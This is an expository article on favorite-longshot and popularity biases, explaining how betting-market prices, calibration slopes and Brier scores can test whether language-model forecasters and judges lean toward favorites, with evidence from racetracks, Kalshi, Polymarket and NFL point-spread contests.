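# Favorite-longshot and popularity biases in language-model forecasters and judges

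## How prices reveal a bias toward favorites or longshots

Large language models are computer programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People now use them as forecasters, to predict events such as elections or football matches, and as judges, to grade answers or pick the better of two in place of human raters. In either job, a model may lean toward the favorite, the majority view or the best-known name. This lean is often correct, since favorites win more often than their opponents. It becomes a bias when it goes further than the odds or the evidence justify. Betting markets help to show when that happens because they put a price on every outcome.

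*WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading models to predict each of the 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup before kickoff. The models picked the bookmaker's favorite in 85.6% to 90.4% of matches, depending on the model. Their predictions were right 63.9% of the time on average, while always picking the favorite would have been right 64.4% of the time.

Picking the favorite in nine matches out of ten is not evidence of bias, even when favorites win fewer than two matches in three. Suppose that in every match the favorite has a 64% chance of winning, the underdog has a 14% chance, and the chance of a draw is 23% (the figures are rounded). Someone who always picks the favorite is right 64% of the time. Someone who picks each outcome in proportion to its chance is right a little under half the time. When only correct picks count, the best policy is therefore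 to pick the favorite every time. To detect a bias, one has to know the price of a bet on the favorite.

### From odds to probabilities

Decimal odds give the total payout on a one-dollar bet, including the returned dollar. Odds are fair when the average payout equals the stake, and fair decimal odds are therefore one divided by the probability of winning, as Whelan (2026), in *Basics of Betting Markets*, explains to university students. Odds of 3 would stand for a chance of one in three. Bookmakers pay less than fair odds, because the difference is their income, so the raw figures for a match add up to more than 100%. Take a match with odds of 1.50 on the stronger team, 4.20 on the draw and 7.00 on the weaker team:

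| Outcome | Decimal odds | One divided by the odds | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger team wins | 1.50 | 0.667 | 63.6% |
| Draw | 4.20 | 0.238 | 22.7% |
| Weaker team wins | 7.00 | 0.143 | 13.6% |
| Sum | | 1.048 | 100% (before rounding) |

The excess over 1, here 4.8%, is the overround. Dividing each raw figure by the sum removes it and leaves the implied probability, the chance that the price stands for. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Calculating The Bookmaker's Margin*, use the same sum to work out what a bettor can expect back: one divided by 1.048, or about 95 cents on the dollar. (They give the name "overround" to the whole sum, a common habit in betting guides.)

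Both calculations assume that the bookmaker takes the same proportional margin on every outcome. In practice the margin tends to be larger on longshots, the outcomes the market treats as very unlikely, so simple division leaves their implied probabilities too high. Koning and Zijm (2022), in *Betting market efficiency and prediction in binary choice models*, compare simple division with Shin's 1993 formula. In Shin's model, a few bettors are insiders who already know the winner. Because a winning bet on a longshot pays so much, bookmakers protect themselves by cutting the odds on longshots in particular, and the formula reverses this cut. For the match above, the formula gives about 64.7%, 22.3% and 12.9%.

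The underdog's probability falls by less than one percentage point, but that is a twentieth of its chance of winning. Štrumbelj (2016), in *A Comment on the Bias of Probabilities Derived From Betting Odds*, found that simple division produces biased probabilities, and that the available methods differ enough to lead to contradictory conclusions about how uncertain matches are. If a model rates favorites one percentage point above the market, the gap may come from the method used to convert odds to probabilities.

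Converting prices to probabilities takes less arithmetic in prediction markets. Traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents implies a roughly 30% chance.

### Two opposite errors

The favorite-longshot bias is a market pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes earn lower average returns than bets on likely ones (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026, *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*), which means that longshots are overpriced and favorites underpriced. Researchers have documented it since the 1940s, first at racetracks, but *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites baseball and ice hockey betting in which the pattern is reversed.

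A forecaster or bettor has a favorite bias if they rate the favorite more highly than its price warrants. In the example match, a bet on the stronger team at 1.50 breaks even if that team wins 66.7% of the time. Suppose the true chances are the implied ones, which give the stronger team 63.6%. A bettor who overrates this favorite at 75% expects to gain 12.5 cents per dollar bet but loses about 4.5 cents on average. A bettor who overrates the longshot at 18% expects to gain 26 cents at odds of 7.00 but also loses about 4.5 cents.

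The two faults push prices in opposite directions. Where many people overpay for longshots, the market has a favorite-longshot bias, and it makes sense to lean toward favorites. If the stronger team has decimal odds of 1.50 and wins 68% of the time, betting on it returns an average of $1.02 per dollar, so a model's pick of that team is good value. Picking the favorite can therefore be a mistake in one market and sound judgment in another. The terminology can be confusing because Koning and Zijm use "favourite bias" for odds that underprice favorites, which is the same thing as the favorite-longshot bias.

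### Calibration and the Brier score

A set of probabilities is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To test market prices for this, researchers collect many contracts whose results they know and fit the equation

logit P(event) = a + b · logit(price)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The logit turns a probability into a number that is zero at 50% and grows without limit toward either extreme. Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. The number b is the calibration slope.

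When a is zero and b is above 1, true chances lie further from 50% than prices do, so longshots are overpriced and favorites are underpriced. Suppose b = 1.2 and the price is 10%. The logit of 10% is −2.197, and multiplying it by 1.2 gives −2.637, which corresponds to a probability of about 6.7%. A buyer who pays 10 cents for this contract loses about a third of the stake on average. A contract priced at 90 cents is worth 93.3 cents, so its buyer gains under 4% on average. The error is 3.3 points in both cases, but it is a much larger share of 10 cents than of 90.

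*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) fitted this equation to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before the result, the slope was 1.83. With the intercept left out, a price of 70 cents then implies a chance of about 83%. For weather contracts in their last hour, the slope was 0.69, so the same price implies a chance of about 64%. A slope below 1 means prices are too extreme and favorites cost too much.

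The intercept a measures a different bias, one that shifts favorites and longshots in the same direction. With b = 1 and a = −0.3, a contract priced at 50 cents has a true chance of only 43%, and every other "yes" contract is also overpriced. Le therefore uses both numbers to convert a price into a corrected probability. The slope can be safely interpreted on its own only when the intercept is small.

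The equation works for any source of probabilities. The medical paper *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* applies it to predicted risks for patients, and we can also use a language model's forecasts in place of the price. A slope below 1 then means that the model's forecasts are too extreme, with probabilities that are too high for favorites and too low for longshots.

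Calibration is only part of forecasting quality. If favorites as a group win 64% of their matches, a forecaster who gives every favorite 64% is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish strong favorites from weak ones. The usual measure of overall quality is the Brier score, introduced in a paper on weather forecasts, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores indicate better forecasts.

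Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, show with a small example why counting correct picks cannot reveal a bias toward favorites or longshots. An event has a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both pick the same outcome, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. The Brier score does not show the direction of an error, however. Forecasts of 70% and 50% for the same event would both have an expected score of 0.25, although one is too high and the other too low, so a study of favorite bias also needs the slope.

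Brier scores also need care when compared across studies, because their scales can differ. Yang and colleagues average squared errors over yes-or-no questions, where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) adds up the squared errors for win, draw and loss, so a forecast of one third for each outcome scores 0.67.

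### Agreement with the market is a separate matter

A model's forecasts can be compared with market prices before results are known, but the comparison doesn't show whether the prices were right. Ding and colleagues collected probabilities from four models for all 104 World Cup matches. Each model's probabilities for the first-named team stayed very close to the betting odds, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

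A high correlation also doesn't rule out a lean toward favorites. A forecaster who moved every market probability 1.5 times as far from 50%, turning 60% into 65% and 70% into 80%, would correlate with the market perfectly. The slope from a regression of the model's forecasts on the prices would reveal this, because it measures how much more extreme the model is than the market. But it doesn't show whether the model or the market is wrong. If the market has the favorite-longshot bias described above, with b = 1.2, a model that gives 6.7% to an outcome priced at 10% seems to neglect longshots when compared with the price, yet 6.7% is exactly how often such outcomes happen. A model that copied the price would look unbiased in the regression but have the same bias as the market.

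The regression has to include the outcomes to separate these cases. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built on language models, predicts outcomes from a weighted average of the market price and the system's forecast, with weights that cannot be negative and must add up to one. On the MarketLiquid benchmark, the price alone was more accurate than the system, but the blend gave about a third of the weight to the system's forecasts and did better than either. Some of the system's disagreements with the market were therefore informative, which a study measuring only distance from the market could not have shown.

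### Three tests for a lean

**Choices at a point spread.** A point spread, or handicap, gives the weaker side a head start. If Everton gets a two-goal head start against Manchester City, a bet on Everton wins even if Everton loses by one goal. With a well-chosen spread, each side of the bet wins about half the time. Over many matches, even a perfect forecaster would pick the favorite about half the time, so a model that picks it much more often has a bias toward favorites that their strength alone cannot explain. Researchers have given human bettors the same kind of choice.

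The picks show the model's lean toward favorites before any game is played, but they don't show its cause. The model may have answered the easier question of who will win, or it may have picked a team because it is famous. The picks also don't show how much the lean costs, because when both sides have equal chances and equal odds, backing favorites loses no more than any other way of picking.

The design works only if the two sides of a handicap bet are about equally likely to win, and in soccer they often are not. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, studied 84,230 European matches and found that bookmakers usually adjust the odds rather than the handicap. A tenth of the odds were below 1.77 and a tenth were above 2.08. If a match had those odds on its two sides and no refund were possible, the implied chances would be 54% and 46%, and a model that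 picked the likelier side would not be making a mistake. The handicap market is still a good yardstick once the odds are taken into account, because its implied probabilities showed no favorite-longshot bias, while the win, draw and loss odds for the same matches did.

One design records a model's probability and the market price at the same moment, then compares both with the outcome. With enough events, the outcomes can show that the model's probabilities are wrong, and in which direction. Yang and colleagues also turn the forecasts into bets, putting one dollar on "yes" or "no", whichever has the higher ratio of the model's probability to the price. The average payout measures the model against the market. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than a rival can still earn more under this rule if its better forecasts are for events the market has mispriced.

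Yang and colleagues give every model the same news summaries and the latest market prices, so a forecast close to the price may be a copy of it. The comparison also cannot identify what causes a bias. Strong teams are usually famous too, so match results cannot separate the effect of strength from the effect of fame.

Separating a preference for fame or position from a preference for merit requires an experiment that changes only the fame or position. For example, a researcher can show a model the same product description under a well-known brand name and under an invented one, or give a model judge the same two answers in both orders. If the choice shifts systematically, the name or position caused the shift. This design suits model judges because their verdicts usually have no price or later result to check them against. It can detect popularity bias (a preference for the famous option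 apart from its merit), position bias (a preference for a place in the list) and bandwagon bias (a preference for whatever the majority is said to prefer).

An effect of position is the safest to treat as an error, because the order of two answers carries no information about their quality. But a buyer who knows nothing else about two products may reasonably expect the established brand to be more reliable, so an experiment on fame has to make the options equally good and make that clear to the model. Even when an experiment finds an effect, it doesn't show how often the effect changes decisions in ordinary use, where options are seldom so evenly matched.

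### Why picks are easier to measure than profits

It takes far fewer bets to detect a model's bias toward favorites from its choices than from its winnings. Suppose a model bets once on each of 104 World Cup matches, and both sides of every bet are equally likely to win. An unbiased model would pick the favorite about 50% of the time, with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 104), or 4.9 percentage points. A model that picks the favorite 65% of the time is three standard errors away from that. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about two times in a thousand.

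If favorites are slightly too expensive, the model's lean toward them might lower its win rate from 50% to 48%. Over the same 104 bets, the standard error is again 4.9 points, so a two-point gap can't be distinguished from chance. The model would have to place about 2,400 bets, or 23 World Cups' worth, for the gap to equal the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors. Even then, a true win rate of 48% would cross the threshold only half the time. A four-in-five chance of detecting it takes about 4,900 bets. A two-point effect is realistic because the bookmaker's whole margin is about that large. At odds of 1.92, the average in Hegarty and Whelan's handicap data, a bettor needs to win 52.1% of bets to break even.

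Testing more models on the same matches adds less evidence than it seems to. The six models that Wang and colleagues tested all picked the same outcome in 76% of matches, so their bets would largely win and lose together.

Bias is harder to measure in longshots because their returns vary so much. A contract bought at 8 cents either returns 1,150% or loses everything, and the variance of that return is more than eleven times that of a fair even-money bet. Trades on the same contract also share a single result, so even millions of trades can provide few independent tests. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe estimate from 588 million Polymarket trades that money spent on contracts below 10 cents lost 19% on average, but the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

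## How racetracks and prediction markets price longshots

Researchers first found the favorite-longshot bias at American racetracks, where betting is parimutuel. The track pools all the money bet on a race, keeps a cut and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner, so the odds depend only on how bettors split their money, not on a bookmaker. A horse that attracts 5% of the pool has an implied probability of 5%, and anyone with enough race results can check whether such horses win one race in twenty.

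Richard Griffith found in 1949 that bettors put too much money on horses with little chance and too little on favorites. Mukhtar Ali found the same pattern in 1977 in more than 20,000 races. In 1988 Richard Thaler and William Ziemba brought it to a wider audience of economists in a review of racetrack and lottery betting. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) used data on 6.4 million horse starts in US races from 1992 to 2001. Bets at odds of 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, compared with 23% for bets on horses picked at random and 5.5% for bets on the favorite in every race. Bets on favorites still lost money because the track's cut was larger than the gain from the bias.

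### Four explanations

Some bettors may know the true chances and still prefer longshots because they enjoy a small chance of a large prize. Economists have offered this explanation since the 1960s. It predicts that average returns fall as the odds lengthen, since bettors accept a lower average return for a bigger possible payout.

Other bettors may want the best average return but misjudge the chances. Kahneman and Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, found that people choosing among gambles tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Page and Clemen, in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe a related habit of starting from equal chances for every outcome on a list and then adjusting too little. In a field of ten horses, the starting point is 10% each, which is far too high for the weakest horse.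 If this habit is the cause, the bias should grow with the number of outcomes.

Shin's explanation, which underlies the odds-conversion formula described earlier, is that bookmakers set odds to protect themselves against insiders. It predicts a larger bias where insiders are more common. It applies only where someone sets the odds and bears the losses, so it does not fit parimutuel racetracks, where the track takes the same cut whichever horse wins.

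Ottaviani and Sørensen explain the bias without a bookmaker and without assuming that bettors love risk or misjudge what they know. Each bettor has a little private information and bets without seeing the final odds. Suppose two horses look equally strong, and each bettor gets an independent tip that names the true winner 60% of the time. If 60 of 100 bettors back horse A with equal stakes, its implied probability is 60%. But given 60 tips for A and 40 for B, A's true chance is above 99.9%. If 6 of 10 bettors back A, the true chance is 69%, and if 3 of 5 do, it is exactly 60%. With only one bettor, the horse they back has an implied probability of 100% but a true chance of 60%, so the odds overprice the favorite. The bias should therefore grow with the number of informed bettors, and it can reverse when the odds reflect more noise than information.

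### What combination bets reveal

Researchers cannot separate love of risk from misjudgment using only bets on a single winner. If bets on horses with a 1% chance of winning sell at a price that implies 2%, bettors may believe the chance is 2%, or they may be paying extra for a shot at a large payout. Snowberg and Wolfers separated the two explanations by using combination bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor names the first two horses in order.

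Suppose that bets on a single winner are priced as if horses with a 10% chance of winning had a 12% chance, and horses with a 1% chance had a 2% chance. Horse A has a 10% chance of winning, and if it wins, horse B has a 10% chance of coming second. An exacta on A and B therefore has a true chance of 1%. Bettors who love risk care only about the prize and the chance of winning it, so they should price the exacta like any other 1% chance, at an implied 2%. Bettors who misjudge each step should value it at 12% of 12%, or 1.44%. Before the track's cut, the decimal odds would be 50 if bettors love risk and 69 if they misjudge each step.

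Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudgment of probabilities predicted the prices of combination bets better than love of risk did. Their test assumes that people judge a combination step by step. Someone who correctly worked out that a combination had a 1% chance of winning, and then treated it as 2%, would pay exactly what a risk lover pays, so the test could not distinguish the two.

Kalshi now sells a similar contract, the parlay, which pays only if several separate bets all win. According to *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, parlays across different games cost more than the product of the individual bets' prices, and the excess grows with the number of bets. The paper used individual bets from a stage of trading when their prices were accurate, so errors in those prices cannot explain the excess. It attributes the excess to a markup on parlays, although a taste for large prizes among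 bettors would also raise parlay prices.

### The reverse bias in baseball

Woodland and Woodland (1994) found the opposite pattern in Major League Baseball betting, where bets on underdogs had better returns than bets on favorites. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* cites the same reversal in some point-spread bets, as well as in the ice hockey betting mentioned earlier. It also lists bookmakers' risk aversion among the proposed explanations for biased odds.

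Baseball underdogs have better chances than racetrack longshots. Even a weak team often has at least a one-in-three chance of winning, so an error that mainly affects very small probabilities can have little effect on baseball odds. That may explain why the racetrack pattern is missing in baseball, but not why it reverses.

### Kalshi: makers and takers

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 contracts on Kalshi, a federally licensed US prediction market, from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. They used each contract's final price and, where available, its daily prices over the previous ten days. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees. Losses shrank as prices rose, and contracts above 50 cents earned small profits, which were statistically significant above 70 cents.

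The average return on a contract was −20% before fees, even though every dollar one trader loses goes to another. The average can be negative because it counts every contract equally, whatever it cost. Suppose one trader pays 5 cents for "yes", another pays 95 cents for "no", and "yes" wins 3% of the time. The first trader's expected return is −40% and the second's is +2.1%, which average to −19%, although together they get back exactly the dollar they put in.

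Every Kalshi trade has a maker, who posts an offer and waits, and a taker, who accepts it. In the period studied, only takers paid fees. For a contract priced at P dollars, the fee was 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars. This was nearly 7% of the price of a 5-cent contract, but only about 0.35% of the price of a 95-cent contract. Takers lost 31.5% on average and makers lost 9.6%, though makers who bought at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

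Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, so fees and takers' impatience cannot be the whole explanation. These losses also make it hard to apply Shin's account to exchanges, because a maker who feared insiders would charge more when selling longshots but would have no reason to overpay when buying them.

Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about the chances. Those with extreme views accept the available price at once, while those with milder views post an offer at a better price and risk finding no partner. In this model, disagreement alone gives the wrong result, because makers would profit at every price and do best on cheap contracts. The model fits the data only if average beliefs also lean toward 50%:

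average belief = true chance + β · (50% − true chance)

The best-fitting values of β run from 0.06 to 0.12. At 0.09, traders on average treat a 5% chance as 9% and a 95% chance as 91%. This modest misjudgment is enough to produce very large percentage losses on cheap contracts. The model assumes traders care only about expected profit, so it doesn't test whether a model with risk-loving traders would fit equally well.

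Professional traders could in principle remove the bias by buying underpriced favorites. Bürgi and colleagues suggest several reasons why they had not. Most markets were too small to interest them, since even in the busiest tenth, total trading averaged only $526,245 per contract. The purchases were also risky, since the makers' 2.6% average return had a standard deviation of 33%. And traders may not have known about the bias. It was present at every level of trading volume, but it was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024.

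### Polymarket: one set of trades, three averages

For Polymarket, the answer depends on how researchers average the returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe calculated them in three ways from the same 588 million trades:

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped | +4.1% | +0.39% |

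An event such as a presidential election can have a separate contract for every candidate. Suppose one event has ten longshot contracts that return −20% on average, and another has a single longshot contract that returns +28%. The average return is −15.6% across contracts but +4% across events. On Polymarket, longshot returns were worse in events with many contracts and in events where people spent the most on longshots. If people start from equal chances for every outcome on a list, longshots should return less in events with more contracts. The evidence for this idea is weak, because longshot returns did not fall steadily as the number of contracts rose.

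The dollar-weighted figure best measures what happened to the money bet, but its confidence interval includes zero. The figure for contracts is much more precise, with a 95% interval from −8.4% to −4.2%. The returns on favorites are positive under all three methods, and their intervals exclude zero.

The bias was most consistent in politics and cryptocurrency. Political longshots lost 16% when contracts were weighted equally and 46% when they were weighted by dollars, while political favorites gained between 1% and 1.5%. Sports did not show this pattern of losses on longshots and gains on favorites. Sports longshots gained 2.4% with equal weighting and 18% with dollar weighting, but the interval for the dollar-weighted gain runs from −75% to +111%, so it is not good evidence of a reverse bias.

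Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also used the trading records to examine the rival explanations. With each contract counted equally, the largest pricing errors came in the middle of the range, whereas they should be near 0 and 100 cents if bettors misjudged extreme probabilities most. Contracts around 35 cents won about 6 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and those around 60 cents won about 7 points more often. For contracts priced below 10 cents, the errors were around half a point or less, and they become large percentage losses only because the purchase price is so small.

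The records also show that some people repeatedly buy longshots. The 10% of accounts that had favored longshots most in the past made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value. These accounts lost 22% on those purchases and the others lost 20%, so a small group of enthusiasts does not account for most of the losses. Love of risk could still be a cause, because if enthusiasts push up the price of a longshot, everyone who buys at that price gets the same poor return.

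Trading volume gives some support to Ottaviani and Sørensen's account. Bets on longshots lost 29% in the group of contracts with the most previous trading and between 4% and 7% in the other three groups. Heavily traded contracts probably attract more informed bettors, in which case their model predicts a stronger bias. But these contracts also differ from others in many ways, and the model describes a betting pool in which nobody can respond to the final odds, whereas Polymarket traders see the current price before they buy.

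### Differences by subject and time

Le measured how the calibration slope (above 1 where favorites are too cheap, below 1 where they are too expensive) changes with the subject and the time left before a contract closes. These are some of the results for Kalshi:

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
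| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

The political result also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope is 1.45. Sports prices there are close to calibrated, with an average slope of 1.06. Evidence from both exchanges therefore suggests that sports prices a day or two before the result need little correction. Bookmakers' odds may differ, since Hegarty and Whelan found the favorite-longshot bias in win, draw and loss odds for European soccer.

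Bürgi and colleagues also studied Kalshi but rank the subjects differently. They found one of the weakest biases in politics and the strongest in cryptocurrency. Part of the disagreement probably comes from weighting, because Bürgi and colleagues count each recorded price once, while Le's slopes give more weight to larger trades. In political markets, trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. The samples also differ. Two thirds of the prices in the Bürgi study are either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more, while Le excludes prices below 5 cents and above 95.

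Le's individual slopes are also noisy, because thousands of trades can depend on one election. Once Le allowed for this, estimation error accounted for about half of the variation among the slopes. The contrast between underpriced political favorites and overpriced weather favorites remained after the adjustment.

Prices tend to be closer to 50% when the result is further off, and Page and Clemen offer an explanation that doesn't require traders to misjudge the odds. Money tied up in a contract earns no interest. Suppose traders want a 10% return for waiting, and a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 80 cents. A buyer must think the event's chance is above 88% (0.80 × 1.1), which is 8 points above the price. A trader on the other side puts up only 20 cents, so needs just a 22% chance of winning, and will bet against the event if its chance seems to be below 78%, only 2 points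 under the price. When beliefs cluster around a single value, the wait deters more buyers of the favorite than sellers, and its price falls.

Page and Clemen studied 1,787 prediction markets that lasted longer than a month. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end but biased for more distant events. Only traders willing to accept a low return for waiting could profit from the bias. Waiting cannot explain all of the bias on Kalshi, though, because Bürgi and colleagues found about the same bias in closing prices as in prices ten days earlier.

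*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games from March to May 2026. Prices were accurate between half an hour and four hours before the market closed. But in the last ten minutes, the slope rose to 1.62 in basketball, 2.05 in baseball and 4.56 in hockey, and hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never won.

The paper's suggested explanation, that traders with losing positions overpay for the other side as insurance, conflicts with the measured slopes. Overpaying would make favorites too expensive, but the slopes mean that they were too cheap. The result may come partly from sorting trades by how long before the end of the game they were made, since nobody knows in advance when a game will end. If a hockey team ties the score late, the game goes to overtime, and trades made before the goal may no longer fall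 within the last ten minutes. The trades in that group therefore come disproportionately from games in which the trailing team failed to recover.

In weather markets, the favorite-longshot bias reverses near the end, and favorites become overpriced. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, studied bets on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, contracts priced from 75 to 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Two days ahead, longshots were overpriced by less than one percentage point.

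Qiu and Qiu then checked the result on data from a later month. In a simulation with only 184 bets, betting against favorites in the last 12 hours returned 51% after fees, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 103%. The simulation used average trade prices, which a real bettor might not have been able to get. The direction of the result is more credible than the size of the profit because it agrees with Le's low slopes for weather on Kalshi.

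### Nate Silver's case for underdogs

In August 2026 the statistician and political forecaster Nate Silver argued that prediction markets overrate favorites. Blockworks' newsletter *Thursday Links* reported the argument and his main example, Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate. The day before the vote, prices on Kalshi implied that Abdul El-Sayed had a 97% chance of winning and almost no chance of winning by less than three percentage points. He won by less than one point.

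Silver says polls of congressional primaries are often wildly inaccurate, so traders should have been less certain. In Silver's view, people treat market prices as infallible. Media outlets name a frontrunner, traders raise the price, and the outlets then report on the frontrunner with more confidence because the price is higher. Silver advises people to consider betting on underdogs.

Fortune (2026) gives two more examples. Prediction markets gave Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing from the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, and gave Representative Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning a Republican primary in Kentucky. Both lost, but a quarter of candidates with a 75% chance should lose, and journalists have little reason to write about the ones who win. The Michigan example is more telling because the market put such a high probability on the margin, but it is still a single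 race. Testing whether 97% favorites win only 93% of the time would take many races, because the difference is only between three and seven upsets per hundred.

The larger datasets show the opposite for politics as a whole. Political favorites were underpriced in Le's data from both exchanges, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buying them on Polymarket was profitable. The pattern also appears outside presidential elections, as Le's slopes for contracts on governors' races and the New York mayoral race were above 1 at every horizon.

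Silver could still be right about primaries with few reliable polls. Le's data end in 2025, and a broad political average could hide an error in one kind of race. *Everything you wanted to know about prediction markets, with Rajiv Sethi* (Morris, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Sethi, an economist, and the host concluded that markets are well calibrated but cannot forecast very accurately when information is sparse. Sparse information alone does not make prices too extreme, because a well-calibrated market would set prices closer to the middle. Silver claims that traders in these races fail to make that adjustment. Testing his claim would require the prices and results of many such primaries, including those without an upset.

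Market prices are a good benchmark for forecasters, but their errors depend on the subject and the time left. In Le's Kalshi data, political contracts that cost 75 cents won about 89% of the time, while weather contracts at the same price won about 69% of the time. A language model that gave 85% to a 75-cent political contract would be closer than the market to the observed win rate, but the same forecast for a 75-cent weather contract would be about 16 points too high.

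## What people choose when a point spread makes both sides equal

In the markets described so far, a bettor has to weigh a favorite's chance of winning against its price. A point spread simplifies this by giving bettors on either side about the same chance of winning the bet, at the same price. Suppose the New England Patriots are 7-point favorites over the Pittsburgh Steelers in an American football game. A bet on the Patriots pays only if they win by 8 points or more. A bet on the Steelers pays if they win, tie or lose by 6 points or fewer. If the Patriots win by exactly 7, the bookmaker refunds both bets. A team "covers" the spread when bets on it pay.

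Bettors usually risk $110 to win $100 on either team, so they must win 52.4% of their bets to break even. Since the 7-point spread already accounts for the Patriots being the better team, bettors who only wanted to win would have little reason to pick favorites more than about half the time.

### Levitt's football contest

People pick favorites more than half the time, even when a point spread makes both sides equal. The economist Steven Levitt studied a contest that an online bookmaker ran during the 2001–02 season of the National Football League (NFL). The 285 entrants each paid $250 and picked five games a week against the spread. Whoever had the most correct picks at the end of the season won $42,750. *How Do Markets Function?* (Levitt, 2002) describes the data in full, and the journal version is *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?* (2004).

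The entrants made 19,770 picks on 242 games and chose the favorite 60.6% of the time. The standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap from 50%. Three quarters of the entrants picked favorites more often than underdogs, so the preference was not limited to a few people.

Levitt then checked how favorites had done against the spread over 21 NFL seasons, from 1980 to 2001. The last two columns below convert those results into average returns at the usual price, leaving refunds aside:

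| Games | Picks on the favorite | Favorite covered, 21 seasons | Return on favorites | Return on underdogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 48.2% | −8.0% | −1.1% |
| Favorite at home | 56.1% | 48.8% | −6.8% | −2.3% |
| Favorite visiting | 68.2% | 46.7% | −10.8% | +1.8% |

Favorites did worst in the games where the entrants liked them most. The racetrack pattern is the reverse, with longshots as the poor bets.

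The contest may understate people's usual preference for favorites, because its incentives differed from those of ordinary betting. Entrants won nothing for a single correct pick, and a contest with one large prize rewards picks that rivals haven't made, which should have pushed entrants toward underdogs. Levitt also points out that a preference for favorites need not be irrational, because people may enjoy betting on them more. A language model doesn't bet for enjoyment, so this would not justify the same picks from a model.

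### How bookmakers profit from the lean

According to a common belief, bookmakers choose the spread that splits the money evenly, so that the losers pay the winners and the bookmaker keeps the commission. In the contest, however, at least two thirds of the picks were on one side in almost half of the games. Levitt argues that bookmakers accept this imbalance because they can profit from it. Let f be the share of money on the favorite, p the chance that the favorite covers, and v the commission on losing bets, normally 0.10. The bookmaker's expected profit, per dollar that bettors stand to win, is

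profit = (2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1

The term f + p − 2pf is the share of the money that loses: the favorite's backers when the favorite fails to cover, (1 − p)f, plus the underdog's backers when the favorite covers, p(1 − f). If either p or f is one half, the term is also one half and the profit is 5%. If 63% of the money is on favorites and the bookmaker "shades" the spread, moving it slightly against favorites so that they cover only 48% of the time, the losing share rises to 50.5% and the profit to 6.1%. For the actual mix of picks in the contest, Levitt puts the profit at 6.16%, 23% more than the bookmaker would earn from even chances.

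Bookmakers can shade the spread only so far, because if underdogs covered more than 52.4% of the time, anyone could make money by betting on all of them. NFL underdogs as a whole stayed below that rate, but home underdogs covered 53.3% of the time. Humphreys, Paul and Weinbach, in *Bettor Biases and the ‘Home-Underdog’ Bias in the NFL*, trace this to bettors' fondness for the best teams. They reject an earlier explanation that bettors underestimate how many points home underdogs will score.

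Later studies used real bets. Paul and Weinbach's *Price Setting in the NBA Gambling Market* found that favorites drew a disproportionate share of bets at four bookmakers over three National Basketball Association (NBA) seasons. But underdogs covered the spread only 50.7% of the time, so the bookmakers seem to have shaded the spread only slightly. Humphreys's *The Financial Consequences of Unbalanced Betting on NFL Games* simulated betting using actual volumes from 2005 to 2008. In these simulations, unbalanced betting was profitable for bookmakers, and in some cases more profitable than an even split would have been.

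The account doesn't fit every bookmaker. Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New Entry, Strategic Diversity and Efficiency in Soccer Betting Markets*, divide soccer bookmakers into "position-takers" and "book-balancers". Position-takers resemble the bookmaker in the formula. They seldom change their odds, and they restrict well-informed customers, who would otherwise exploit a shaded price.

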